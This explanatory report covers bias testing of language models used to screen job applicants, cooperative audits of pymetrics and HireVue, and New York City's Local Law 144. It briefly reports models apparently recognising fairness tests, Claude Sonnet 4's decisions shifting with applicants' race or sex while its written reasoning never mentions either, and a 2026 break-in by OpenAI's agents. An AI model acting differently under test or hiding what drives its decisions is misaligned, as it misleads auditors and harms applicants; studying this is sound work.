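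Bone and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by comparing each model before and after post-training. On average, post-training moved callback rates 1.1 to 1.5 points towards Black and female applicants. Nearly all of the shift on race came from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, which had favoured white applicants by about 7 points before post-training and had almost no racial gap afterwards. In these clearest cases, post-training removed a bias without creating the opposite one. The shift against older applicants occurred in eight of the ten models.

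The choice of names can also reverse a result. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names. When they switched to equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Their main finding may therefore be largely an effect of how rare the names were. An applicant with a rare name would still be at a disadvantage, but the developer would have a different problem to fix.

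Finally, the studies measured different decisions. A model could prefer women for interviews and still suggest paying them less. The salary study also varied the descriptions of applicants as well as their names, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

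### Do simple tests predict realistic ones?

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, argue that simple tests can be misleading. They used 111 résumés from information technology and told every model not to discriminate, in four wordings. With a plain prompt, racial gaps were small. They then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The models also favoured women, usually by less.

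The details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason in writing before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With that combined prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone, so the researchers used an older version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The top-10% instruction may matter because it makes more applicants borderline. Meta's page contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but deleting them made little difference.

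Their realistic prompts still lacked a detailed job description, which a real recruiter would normally have. The nearest thing to a replication is *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which paired résumés from the same dataset with job descriptions and tested seven models that reasoned before answering. Five of the models favoured women and five favoured Black applicants, typically by 3 to 5 points. The results support the direction of the earlier finding, though the effects were smaller. The paper doesn't test the main claim, because it didn't compare these prompts with plain ones.

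Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash differed between set-ups. Karvonen and Marks found a racial gap of at least 6 points when the prompt included details about Meta and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Gao and colleagues, who also gave a company name and location but didn't describe its culture, found a gap of 0.4 points. Arcuschin and colleagues reported no racial effect for this model, but they excluded any effect that a model openly cited as a reason. An employer therefore can't assume that a result from one realistic prompt will apply to another, or that Vohra and Ravikiran's null results, which came from minimal prompts, will apply to realistic ones.

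Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names side by side, the models always ranked all four equally. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually described a test of fairness or bias. But they also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. Either way, such a comparison can't reveal a preference. The researchers got usable rankings by spreading the names across applications of varying quality, and the models then rarely identified the request as a test.

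Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. Neither appeared as a factor in any of the model's written reasoning.

### What a name signals

A name may suggest an applicant's family income, education or citizenship as well as race. If a model scores an applicant named "Lakisha" lower than one named "Emily", an auditor can't tell from those two names whether it is responding to race or class. Using hundreds of names helps if their other associations vary, but not if most of the Black names also suggest a poorer background.

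Models can also miss the cues meant to signal an applicant's race. Keita and colleagues gave applicants names, affiliations and sometimes a language, then asked four models to identify their race. The models almost always identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly, but only 48% of the Native American ones. They identified just 8% of the white versions, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A finding of no bias against Native Americans would mean little if the model hadn't identified the applicants as Native American.

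Auditors can check a result by using signals other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed names and instead mentioned membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. Models favoured applicants linked to the Black colleges. Differences in the colleges' prestige might also have explained this, so they used white-box access to the open models to neutralise internal patterns that they had linked to race using separate data. The gap shrank considerably, which is good evidence that the models were responding at least partly to race.

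### Equal treatment with unequal outcomes

Suppose a hiring tool ignores names, rejects everyone who has taken more than a year off work, and accepts everyone else. If 30% of women and 10% of men have taken such a break, the tool selects 70% of the women and 90% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.78. A paired test that changes only names would find no gap, because the tool rejects both "Emily" and "Greg" when they have the same career break. The selection rates that New York City's law requires auditors to publish would show the difference, but not whether the career-break rule is justified.

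In the Texas applications, for example, GPT-3.5 gave minority applicants higher scores in the paired test, yet among the actual applicants, white people were more likely to score at least 4. The estimates were imprecise, and the pattern reversed at a cut-off of 5. Removing names and pronouns barely changed the ratios between the groups' rates. Gaebler and colleagues could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what remained, so a model might respond to the same clues. A tool that picks applicants at random would pass a paired test despite being useless to an employer.

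A test of one decision also doesn't cover the rest of the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments on racial discrimination by employers, of which only 13 followed applicants to a job offer. Those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

Testing one model at a time can also miss what happens when many employers use similar software. An applicant rejected by one biased employer can apply elsewhere, but that helps much less if the other employers' models make the same choice. Bone and colleagues counted applicants whom at least nine of their ten models chose less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of such applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models agreed more about qualifications. After post-training, the share was 20.1% among older applicants and 14.5% among younger ones.

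### Testing before anyone applies

A paired test needs no real applicants, so an employer can run one before advertising a job. Because the auditor assigns each applicant's race and sex, those labels are never missing or inferred. The auditor also doesn't need to know who would have done the job well. As far as Gaebler and colleagues knew, the Texas district did not use AI to assess applicants.

The test has to cover the system the employer will use. These experiments gave general-purpose models instructions written by the researchers. None tested a finished commercial screening product, which might hide names or combine the model's score with other rules. An auditor testing such a product should use the employer's own job descriptions and cut-offs, and include many borderline applicants.

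## Audits carried out with the company's cooperation

Commercial hiring software is hard to test from outside because the company deals with employers, and applicants see at most their own results. An outsider could pose as hundreds of applicants and compare the scores, but would learn little about how the company builds and checks its models. In a cooperative audit, the company lets the auditor examine that process.

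An auditor who can read the code can see whether every path through the program leads to a bias check. If it does, later models will go through that check too. The auditor can also examine the training data to see whether a group is missing or the model uses race as an input. If the auditor finds a fault in an unreleased version, the company can fix it before the software wrongly rejects anyone. *Gender Shades*, by contrast, found errors in products already on sale.

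Companies can also look for such faults on their own, but then the public may never hear about them. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that Amazon abandoned a potential hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Alex Engler adds in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that Amazon kept quiet about it until a Reuters reporter found out. Cooperative audits are meant to combine an insider's access with an outsider's freedom to publish. Two 2020 audits of hiring software differed greatly in how close they came to this.

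### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics, an American startup, screened job applicants with 12 short games and built a separate model for each employer. Typically, 50 to 100 of the employer's best workers played the games, and the model learned how their play differed from that of other people in pymetrics' database. Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race. It claimed to release a model only if it satisfied the four-fifths rule for sex and race. The model had to meet this standard both when the top half of players passed and when only the top 30% did.

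In the summer of 2020 a team from Northeastern University, led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson, checked this claim. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, introduced the term "cooperative audit" for what they had done. The contract fixed the scope of the audit, and within it the team investigated five questions:

| Question | How the team tested it | Finding |
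|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial groups? | Read the source code | Yes |
| Do the models use race or sex as inputs? | Read the code and examined the training data | No, and they don't use obvious substitutes such as zip codes |
| Can faulty or rigged data get a biased model past the check? | Played a dishonest employer and supplied invented data on its workers | The team couldn't do it |
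| Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? | Reviewed the company's procedures | The software wouldn't prevent it, but a second data scientist had to review each model and a checklist of over 100 questions |
| Does the preparation of the data hide bias? | Replaced the company's way of filling in missing data | It had a weakness, but one that didn't change the result |

pymetrics gave the team internal manuals, source code and eight "notebooks", the files in which its data scientists build models. One was blank and seven came from finished projects for employers, including one with all its data. The team worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics provided, so that the code and data couldn't leak. Afterwards the auditors watched an employee build, test and release a model, to confirm that the company really used the code they had read.

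The last question in the table required the raw data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median, the middle value among all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, and groups often differed in how they played, so the median could misrepresent them. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the final report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes how the team deleted values from 8,120 complete records and tried to restore them with seven methods, of which the median was the least accurate. The team then filled the gaps in the bias group with the other six methods and repeated the four-fifths check. The model still passed at every cut-off up to the one that admits only the top 20% of players.

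I think the audit left open how fair the models would be to new people, because pymetrics used the same bias group to search for a fair model and to confirm that it was fair. A model chosen because it did well on that group will probably do slightly worse on others. With 10,000 people the effect should be small, but some models may only narrowly meet the fairness standard. If 30% of one racial group and 24% of another pass, with 2,000 people in each, the impact ratio is 0.80 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.89. pymetrics said that it tested its models again on real applicants after release, but the audit didn't cover those tests.

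pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the whole sum arrived before the team delivered its findings. The company knew which part of its product the team would examine, but not the specific questions or tests. The auditors could publish anything except source code, data and internal manuals, once pymetrics had had 30 days to fix any problem they found. pymetrics could comment on drafts, but the auditors had the final say. Wilson also promised not to take a job with a competitor. The team published that promise, the contract and the budget on its web page, *Algorithm Audits*.

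### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells recorded video interviews and games, which its software can score. ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician and well-known critic of algorithms Cathy O'Neil, audited the software in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of it, a ready-made assessment for people at the start of their careers. The software scored candidates on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability, and ranked them. The top candidates went on to an interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. The audit did not cover HireVue's custom assessments, which might, for example, predict a candidate's future sales.

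ORCAA mainly asked people how HireVue's software could fail and how that would affect them. It interviewed HireVue's staff, one of HireVue's clients, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked the concerns and planned how to deal with them. According to Engler, ORCAA relied on HireVue's documents to decide that the assessment met the legal standard, and did not analyse the company's data or test its models.

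Even so, the audit uncovered a real problem. The software referred about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. After confirming that its training data contained enough short answers, HireVue let the software score them, which closed the gap in referrals. That doesn't show that the candidates were better off, because the software might score a short answer lower than a person would. ORCAA published no comparison of the scores and took HireVue's word that it had made the changes.

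HireVue's existing policy was not to release an assessment if the gap between groups was both statistically significant and large by the four-fifths rule. If only part of the evidence pointed to a problem, it would advise employers not to reject anyone on the basis of the assessment. Suppose an assessment passed 50% of white candidates and 41% of Black candidates, with thousands in each group. The difference would be highly significant, but the impact ratio would be 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold. HireVue could therefore release the assessment with that advice, which an employer could ignore.

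### How HireVue presented the result

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue (2021) quoted this in a press release that January and called the audited product "a representative use case". But ORCAA had written that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging one. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, defended the description in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), saying the product overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took.

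Readers had trouble comparing the press release with the eight-page report. They had to sign a legal agreement to see the report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Engler complained in a Fast Company article, reposted by Low (2021) as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, that he had read the report but couldn't quote it because he had to promise not to share it. HireVue replied that it had been transparent, since anyone could get the report and the press release named the specific use. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

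The press release also announced that HireVue had removed facial analysis from new assessments, though older ones could keep it until their annual review. Engler objected that the audit had not examined facial analysis, the feature that had attracted the most criticism. ORCAA didn't test it, but did record a concern that the software would send candidates with head or face coverings to a human reviewer more often, and that nobody knew whether this would help or hurt them.

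Other auditors disliked the publicity too. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI systems for bias, said HireVue was undermining the whole field by turning ORCAA's thoughtful analysis into marketing. Ryan Carrier, director of the organisation ForHumanity, went further in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), dismissing both the HireVue and the pymetrics reports as "a consulting gig". Carrier's organisation had launched a certification course for AI auditors, so he had an interest in a strict definition of an audit. His description also fits the HireVue audit much better than the pymetrics one, in which the auditors read the code and tried to defeat the bias check.

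### Whether to have an audit, and what it asks

Both companies volunteered, and ORCAA noted that most companies never have an independent audit. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because a company's lawyers fear losing "plausible deniability" if she finds a problem they can't fix. Published cooperative audits therefore probably come mostly from companies that expect to do well, though two cases aren't enough to prove this.

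It is less clear who narrows the scope once a company has agreed to an audit. Engler wrote that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations of HireVue. ORCAA's report mentions no such proposal, and Zuloaga said ORCAA itself asked to concentrate on a single use. He also said HireVue had not limited the auditors' access in any way. If that is true, ORCAA could have tested the models but chose a different method. O'Neil was unable to comment, so the public has only the company's account.

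In the pymetrics case, the company defined the question. The auditors agreed in advance not to challenge its use of the four-fifths rule or its list of groups, and not to examine combinations of race and sex. Suppose that a tool passes 50% of white men, white women and Black men but only 35% of Black women, and that the four groups are the same size. Then 42.5% of women and 50% of men pass, as do 42.5% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants. Both impact ratios are 0.85, so the tool satisfies the rule, and an audit with the agreed scope would miss that Black women pass at only 0.70 times the rate of each other group.

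Wilson and colleagues reply that US regulators had proposed the rule and the categories. pymetrics was interested in studying combinations of these categories, but feared a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to protect a group that regulators did not recognise. That defence is weaker now that the EEOC has approved a rule rescinding its guidelines. The auditors also argue that a company must state its criteria in advance, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it has met them. I agree, but this kind of audit then shows that the company meets its own criteria, and someone else has to judge whether they were the right ones.

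Neither audit tested whether the scores predict who will be good at the job. The pymetrics auditors said this was beyond their expertise as computer scientists. ORCAA considered only whether HireVue's software gave the scores that trained reviewers or psychological tests would have given.

Outsiders have come closer to addressing that question. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict applicants' personalities, without working with either company. Both gave the same person substantially different profiles depending on whether they used a résumé or a LinkedIn page. Crystal also often changed its scores when the same résumé was submitted as plain text instead of a PDF, and software with such inconsistencies could still satisfy the four-fifths rule.

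### Data, money and publication

Both companies supplied the evidence for their own audits. A dishonest company could give an auditor cleaner code or data than it uses, but critics have not shown that either company did so. Wilson and colleagues said they assumed good faith, and the live demonstration let them partly check that assumption.

The auditors had no such check on the bias group. Up to a quarter of players skipped the questions about race and sex, and those who answered might have differed from real applicants. pymetrics gave the auditors a study of the problem, which compared its records with those of four employers and found about 5,600 people in both. Across demographic groups, people were more willing to state their race and sex to pymetrics than to the employers. The auditors found the study somewhat reassuring, although pymetrics had conducted it using its own data.

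Both companies also paid their auditors. Critics infer that this affects the results, but neither case proves it. Engler points out that the more thorough audit came from academics with other sources of income, and the less thorough one from a firm that depends on its clients. This is suggestive, but the two teams also had different skills and methods. Wilson and colleagues defend payment, arguing that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them and graduate students would end up working for nothing. Payment in advance prevents a company from withholding the fee after a bad result, though the company can still hire a different auditor next time.

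The HireVue case shows that a company can control how the public learns about an audit, and the pymetrics contract shows that an auditor can largely prevent this. At pymetrics' request, the auditors still removed a section of their final report on how the company trains its models. They also published the peer-reviewed paper with four pymetrics employees, who they say contributed background and discussion but did not change the methods or results. Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that many researchers nonetheless signed an open letter criticising pymetrics for marketing a "third-party audit" that it had funded and its employees had co-written. The auditors wrote the final report alone, which is a good reason to doubt that pymetrics shaped the findings, but the joint paper made it easy to suspect that it had.

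Finally, both teams of auditors acknowledged that a pass covers only the version and use they examined. Wilson and colleagues passed pymetrics' standard process as of summer 2020, and made no claim about later products or models that the company customised for an employer. Employers could also choose their own cut-offs, so an employer that interviews only the top 10% cannot rely on the auditors' result for cut-offs up to the top 20%. Companies can deal with this by repeating the audit, and in January 2023 HireVue (2023) announced that it had hired another firm, DCI Consulting Group, to audit its algorithms for bias.

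### What auditors say about their work

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing. They interviewed ten leading figures and sent a survey to all the organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit.

| Survey question | Result |
|---|---|
| Auditors who gave a link to audit results when asked for one | 4 of 43 |
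| Auditors who use a standardised framework and set of tools | 7% |
| Auditors who have recommended changes that the organisation didn't make | 80% |
| Auditors who couldn't get a commitment to fix problems within a set time | 28 of 43 |
| Auditors who lacked the power to require changes before deployment | 23 of 43 |
| Auditors who lacked the ability to publish a report | 16 of 43 |
| All respondents who want the law to require some disclosure of results | 82% |
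| All respondents who consider current regulation sufficient | 1% |

The first figure probably understates how much auditors publish, because the survey was anonymous and a link to an audit reveals who carried it out. However, several respondents said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing anything. None of the companies' internal auditors lacked the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of contractors and half of the independent auditors did.

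With only 43 auditors in the sample, the share unable to get a commitment to fix problems could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, even if they had been selected at random. They weren't, and 90 of the 152 respondents were in the United States. Still, auditors described similar problems in interviews. O'Neil said that she can't demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". An internal auditor at a social media company said that companies avoid investigating their data because they would then have to fix what they found. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before publication.

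Auditors benefit from laws that create demand for audits, so they have a reason to emphasise how badly voluntary audits work. But O'Neil's remark is more believable because it is also an admission about her own business. These accounts date from 2021 and 2022, before New York City began requiring audits of hiring tools, and the pressure on auditors may have changed since, though it hasn't disappeared from AI auditing in general. When outside researchers investigated the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, for example, the company could redact their report.

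### Proposals to make auditors more independent

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues look for lessons in other fields, including organic food, nursing homes and children's toys. They compare how each field decides what to audit, who selects and pays the auditor, what access and legal protection the auditor gets, what standards apply, and what has to happen afterwards. They warn that AI audits could end up like environmental and social certificates for companies, which often rest on standards so vague that the certificates mean little.

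Several of their ideas, and similar ones from Costanza-Chock and colleagues, already exist in some form:

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Closest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | The company decides what the auditor sees | The EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers data from large platforms |
| Payment through an independent body | The auditor depends on the client for work | NIST's face recognition tests, which the US government funds |
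| Accreditation of auditors | Anyone can sell an "audit" | Private courses such as ForHumanity's |
| Incident reporting | A pass reveals nothing about later failures | Companies' own complaint systems |
| Mandatory publication | The company controls what the public learns | NIST's entry rules, and New York City's law on hiring tools |

A legal right of access would have the widest effect, because it would also reach companies that never volunteer. But Raji and colleagues doubt that US regulators have the staff to use it, and note that a 2022 bill in Congress would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new positions for this work. They also criticise the Digital Services Act for allowing outside access only to academics, which excludes journalists and campaign groups.

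Under independent payment, a regulator or a common fund would collect the fee, then choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who found a serious fault would not risk losing the next job. NIST's programme shows that bias testing can work without any fee from the developer. It also shows that independent funding doesn't guarantee that the tests measure the right things. Raji and colleagues fault NIST for not measuring demographic differences in its regular tests before 2019, and credit *Gender Shades* with prompting the change.

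In the survey, 75 respondents ranked accreditation last among possible priorities for regulation. Self-interest may partly explain this, since accreditation would affect them, but Costanza-Chock and colleagues also warn that it could exclude journalists and community groups. Respondents split almost evenly over whether the law should define an audit in detail. O'Neil feared that a definition would be too narrow, while O'Sullivan feared that without one, dishonest firms would rush to sell worthless audits.

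Engler wants auditors to examine a representative sample of a company's models, test the code, data or models directly, collect their fee before reporting, and have no other financial ties to the company. He also wants them not to assume the company is acting in good faith. The pymetrics audit meets most of these conditions, but it did assume good faith. The HireVue audit might, in Engler's view, count only as a case study or review. He also suggests making auditors legally liable, as financial auditors can be. When he wrote, an auditor who cleared a discriminatory hiring tool would normally not have been liable to the people the tool rejected.

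Incident reporting would gather complaints about AI systems in use, which might reveal faults that an audit had missed. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found that existing reporting systems were mostly improvised, and that 35% of auditors either didn't know about incident reporting or didn't include it in their audits. Incident reporting would work poorly for hiring unless applicants knew that companies had used software to assess them, so the researchers also want companies to be required to tell people when they do this.

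Mandatory publication deals most directly with O'Neil's difficulty, because a client could not avoid disclosure by hiring a more discreet auditor. Among respondents, 42% wanted the full code, methods and results published, and 39% wanted only the main figures. Costanza-Chock and colleagues worry that competitors or attackers could exploit full disclosure, and suggest that a database open to approved users might be enough in some fields, as with airline safety audits. For a hiring tool, I think the minimum should include the number of people tested and the pass rate for each group, including combinations of race and sex. Publishing these figures would not reveal how the software works, and the HireVue report contained none of them.

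## Audits required by law

New York City makes employers publish the kind of figures that the HireVue report left out. Since July 2023, employers there that screen applicants with certain software have had to get a bias audit every year and post the pass rate for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. The law does not require a good result. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

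### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses AI or statistical modelling to score, rank, classify or recommend people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time or, if fully remote, be associated with an office there. The law doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied.

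The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's 2023 rule, this means the employer relies on the software alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law doesn't apply if an employer gives a software score and an interview equal weight, but it does if the score counts for 51%. Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different legal duties, and an applicant can't see the weights.

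The audit must be done before the employer uses the software, and it expires after a year. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the product, and can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit or have a financial interest in either. But the city keeps no list of approved auditors, and the company chooses its own auditor, so the conflicts of interest in paid audits remain.

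If the software selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. But few employers hire everyone in the top half. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, and the employer interviews the top 10%, which includes 12% of the men and 8% of the women. The auditor would report an impact ratio of 1.00, but the ratio for interviews would be 0.67.

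Auditors normally have to use records of real applicants. An employer that has never used the product can rely on other employers' records or on "test data", which the city barely defines. An employer that already uses it can rely on pooled records only if it contributed its own. Auditors aren't allowed to infer anyone's race or sex, which avoids errors from inferred labels but leaves many applicants out of the calculation.

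Employers must post a summary on their website with the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and the applicant numbers, rates and ratios for each group. They must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.3 can keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so the published figure might help a rejected applicant sue. The fine for using software without an audit is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more.

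### How the same audit could give a different answer

The city's rule includes a sample audit of a résumé screener, with invented records from several employers. The software selected 412 of 797 white applicants, the highest rate of any racial group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is (170 ÷ 390) ÷ (412 ÷ 797) = 0.84, just above the four-fifths mark. The race or sex of another 250 applicants was unknown.

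The table recalculates the ratio under different assumptions about the employers and the missing applicants.

| Assumption | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city's figures | 170 of 390 (43.6%) | 412 of 797 (51.7%) | 0.84 |
| One of two employers in the pool | 70 of 200 (35.0%) | 212 of 397 (53.4%) | 0.66 |
| 38 of the unknown applicants were Black, all selected | 208 of 428 (48.6%) | 412 of 797 (51.7%) | 0.94 |
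| 38 of the unknown applicants were Black, all rejected | 170 of 428 (39.7%) | 412 of 797 (51.7%) | 0.77 |
| All 250 unknown applicants were Black and rejected | 170 of 640 (26.6%) | 412 of 797 (51.7%) | 0.51 |

In the second row, the other employer selected 100 of 190 Black applicants and 200 of 400 white ones, so it slightly favoured Black applicants. Both employers could post the pooled ratio of 0.84, although it describes neither of them. Pooling can also create a gap that no employer has. Suppose one employer selects 60% of every group and another selects 30%. If 80% of white applicants apply to the first and 80% of Black applicants to the second, the pooled rates are 54% and 36%, a ratio of 0.67.

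The rows on missing applicants use a method from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*. If the software selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The last row is an extreme case that is unlikely in practice. The figure of 38 rests on the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants have the same racial mix as the rest, but the software probably did not reject all of them. The ratio would still fall below 0.8 if only 22 of the 250 were rejected Black applicants and the rest belonged to other groups and did not change the white rate.

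Another problem is that ratios for small groups are unreliable. The only ratio below 0.8 in the model audit is for Native American women, of whom the software selected 7 out of 17. Their selection rate is 0.79 times that of white men, the group with the highest rate. If the software had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio would have been 0.90. The 95% confidence interval for their selection rate runs from about 22% to 64%, so this result is very weak evidence for or against bias.

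The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as these women, if the summary explains why and still gives the group's size and selection rate. But a percentage is a poor test of whether a sample is large enough. An auditor with 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, which is enough for a useful estimate. In the city's second model audit, which has 168 applicants, the auditor can't leave out a group of four Pacific Islander men. Three of them scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate, and the auditor compares every other group's rate with that one.

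The first model audit also contains a mistake. Its table of racial groups shows the software selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, but the table that divides them by sex shows only 172 of 395. The 13 extra people can't account for 32 extra selections. With the second set of figures, the Hispanic impact ratio is 0.84 instead of 0.97. Nobody caught this before the city adopted the rule, which suggests that readers of real audits would also miss such errors.

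### What employers have published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

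These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit might:

- not use such software
- not know about the law
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its software
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be withholding it
- have sent its notice to applicants by post or email
- have posted the documents where the students couldn't find them

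Some of these are legal and others are not, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They asked employers to correct the findings, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One of the others had stopped using the software for jobs in the city. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers, such as those that hire warehouse workers, might behave differently.

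Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the ACLU and three universities, searched for much longer and by November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published an audit. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. The team found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for software still in use.

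Wright and colleagues found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 out of 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53% of audits. These results may look different because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 3.4% chance of falling below 0.8, more than half of such audits would contain a low one. Chance alone could produce many low ratios in small groups, so the 53% isn't an estimate of how many products are biased.

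The published audits probably look better than the unpublished ones. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have stopped using the software. An employer that publishes a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, so a lawyer might reasonably consider the fine the smaller risk.

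Many of the audits also reveal little about the employer that posted them. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue products with some identical results, probably because the auditor, DCI Consulting Group, had pooled their data. Pooling is legal, but a reader can't tell how much of the data came from any one employer. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit couldn't show how the product treats real applicants.

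Missing data affected 83% of the audits, and in several of them applicants of unknown race or sex far outnumbered the rest. Among audits that disclosed the number of such applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. One auditor declared that products had "passed" even though it lacked data on most of the applicants.

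Auditors did not all calculate impact ratios the same way. The rule requires them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Many of these auditors had apparently left some groups out when they chose the highest rate.

### What auditors say about the law

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives some of the reasons. Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but most rent their software from vendors, who hold the model and often the records. An early version of the bill made vendors responsible. One interviewee,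 who sold services to companies preparing for an audit, blamed "quite heavy" lobbying by large employment companies for narrowing the law.

The law also leaves much of the work undefined. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software to produce these audits for the firm Eticas, discuss practical difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, including unreliable data and the treatment of small demographic groups.

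Auditors in the interviews thought that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. This is hard to reconcile with the published ratios unless the worst results stay private, though auditors also benefit when people believe their services are needed. They saw some benefits in the law too, since it gave them a standard calculation and led some clients to take more care with AI in general. The interviewee who complained of lobbying saw the law as a poor first attempt that would make later ones better.

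### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites people to report employers that used such software without an audit. But an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know that the employer used it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

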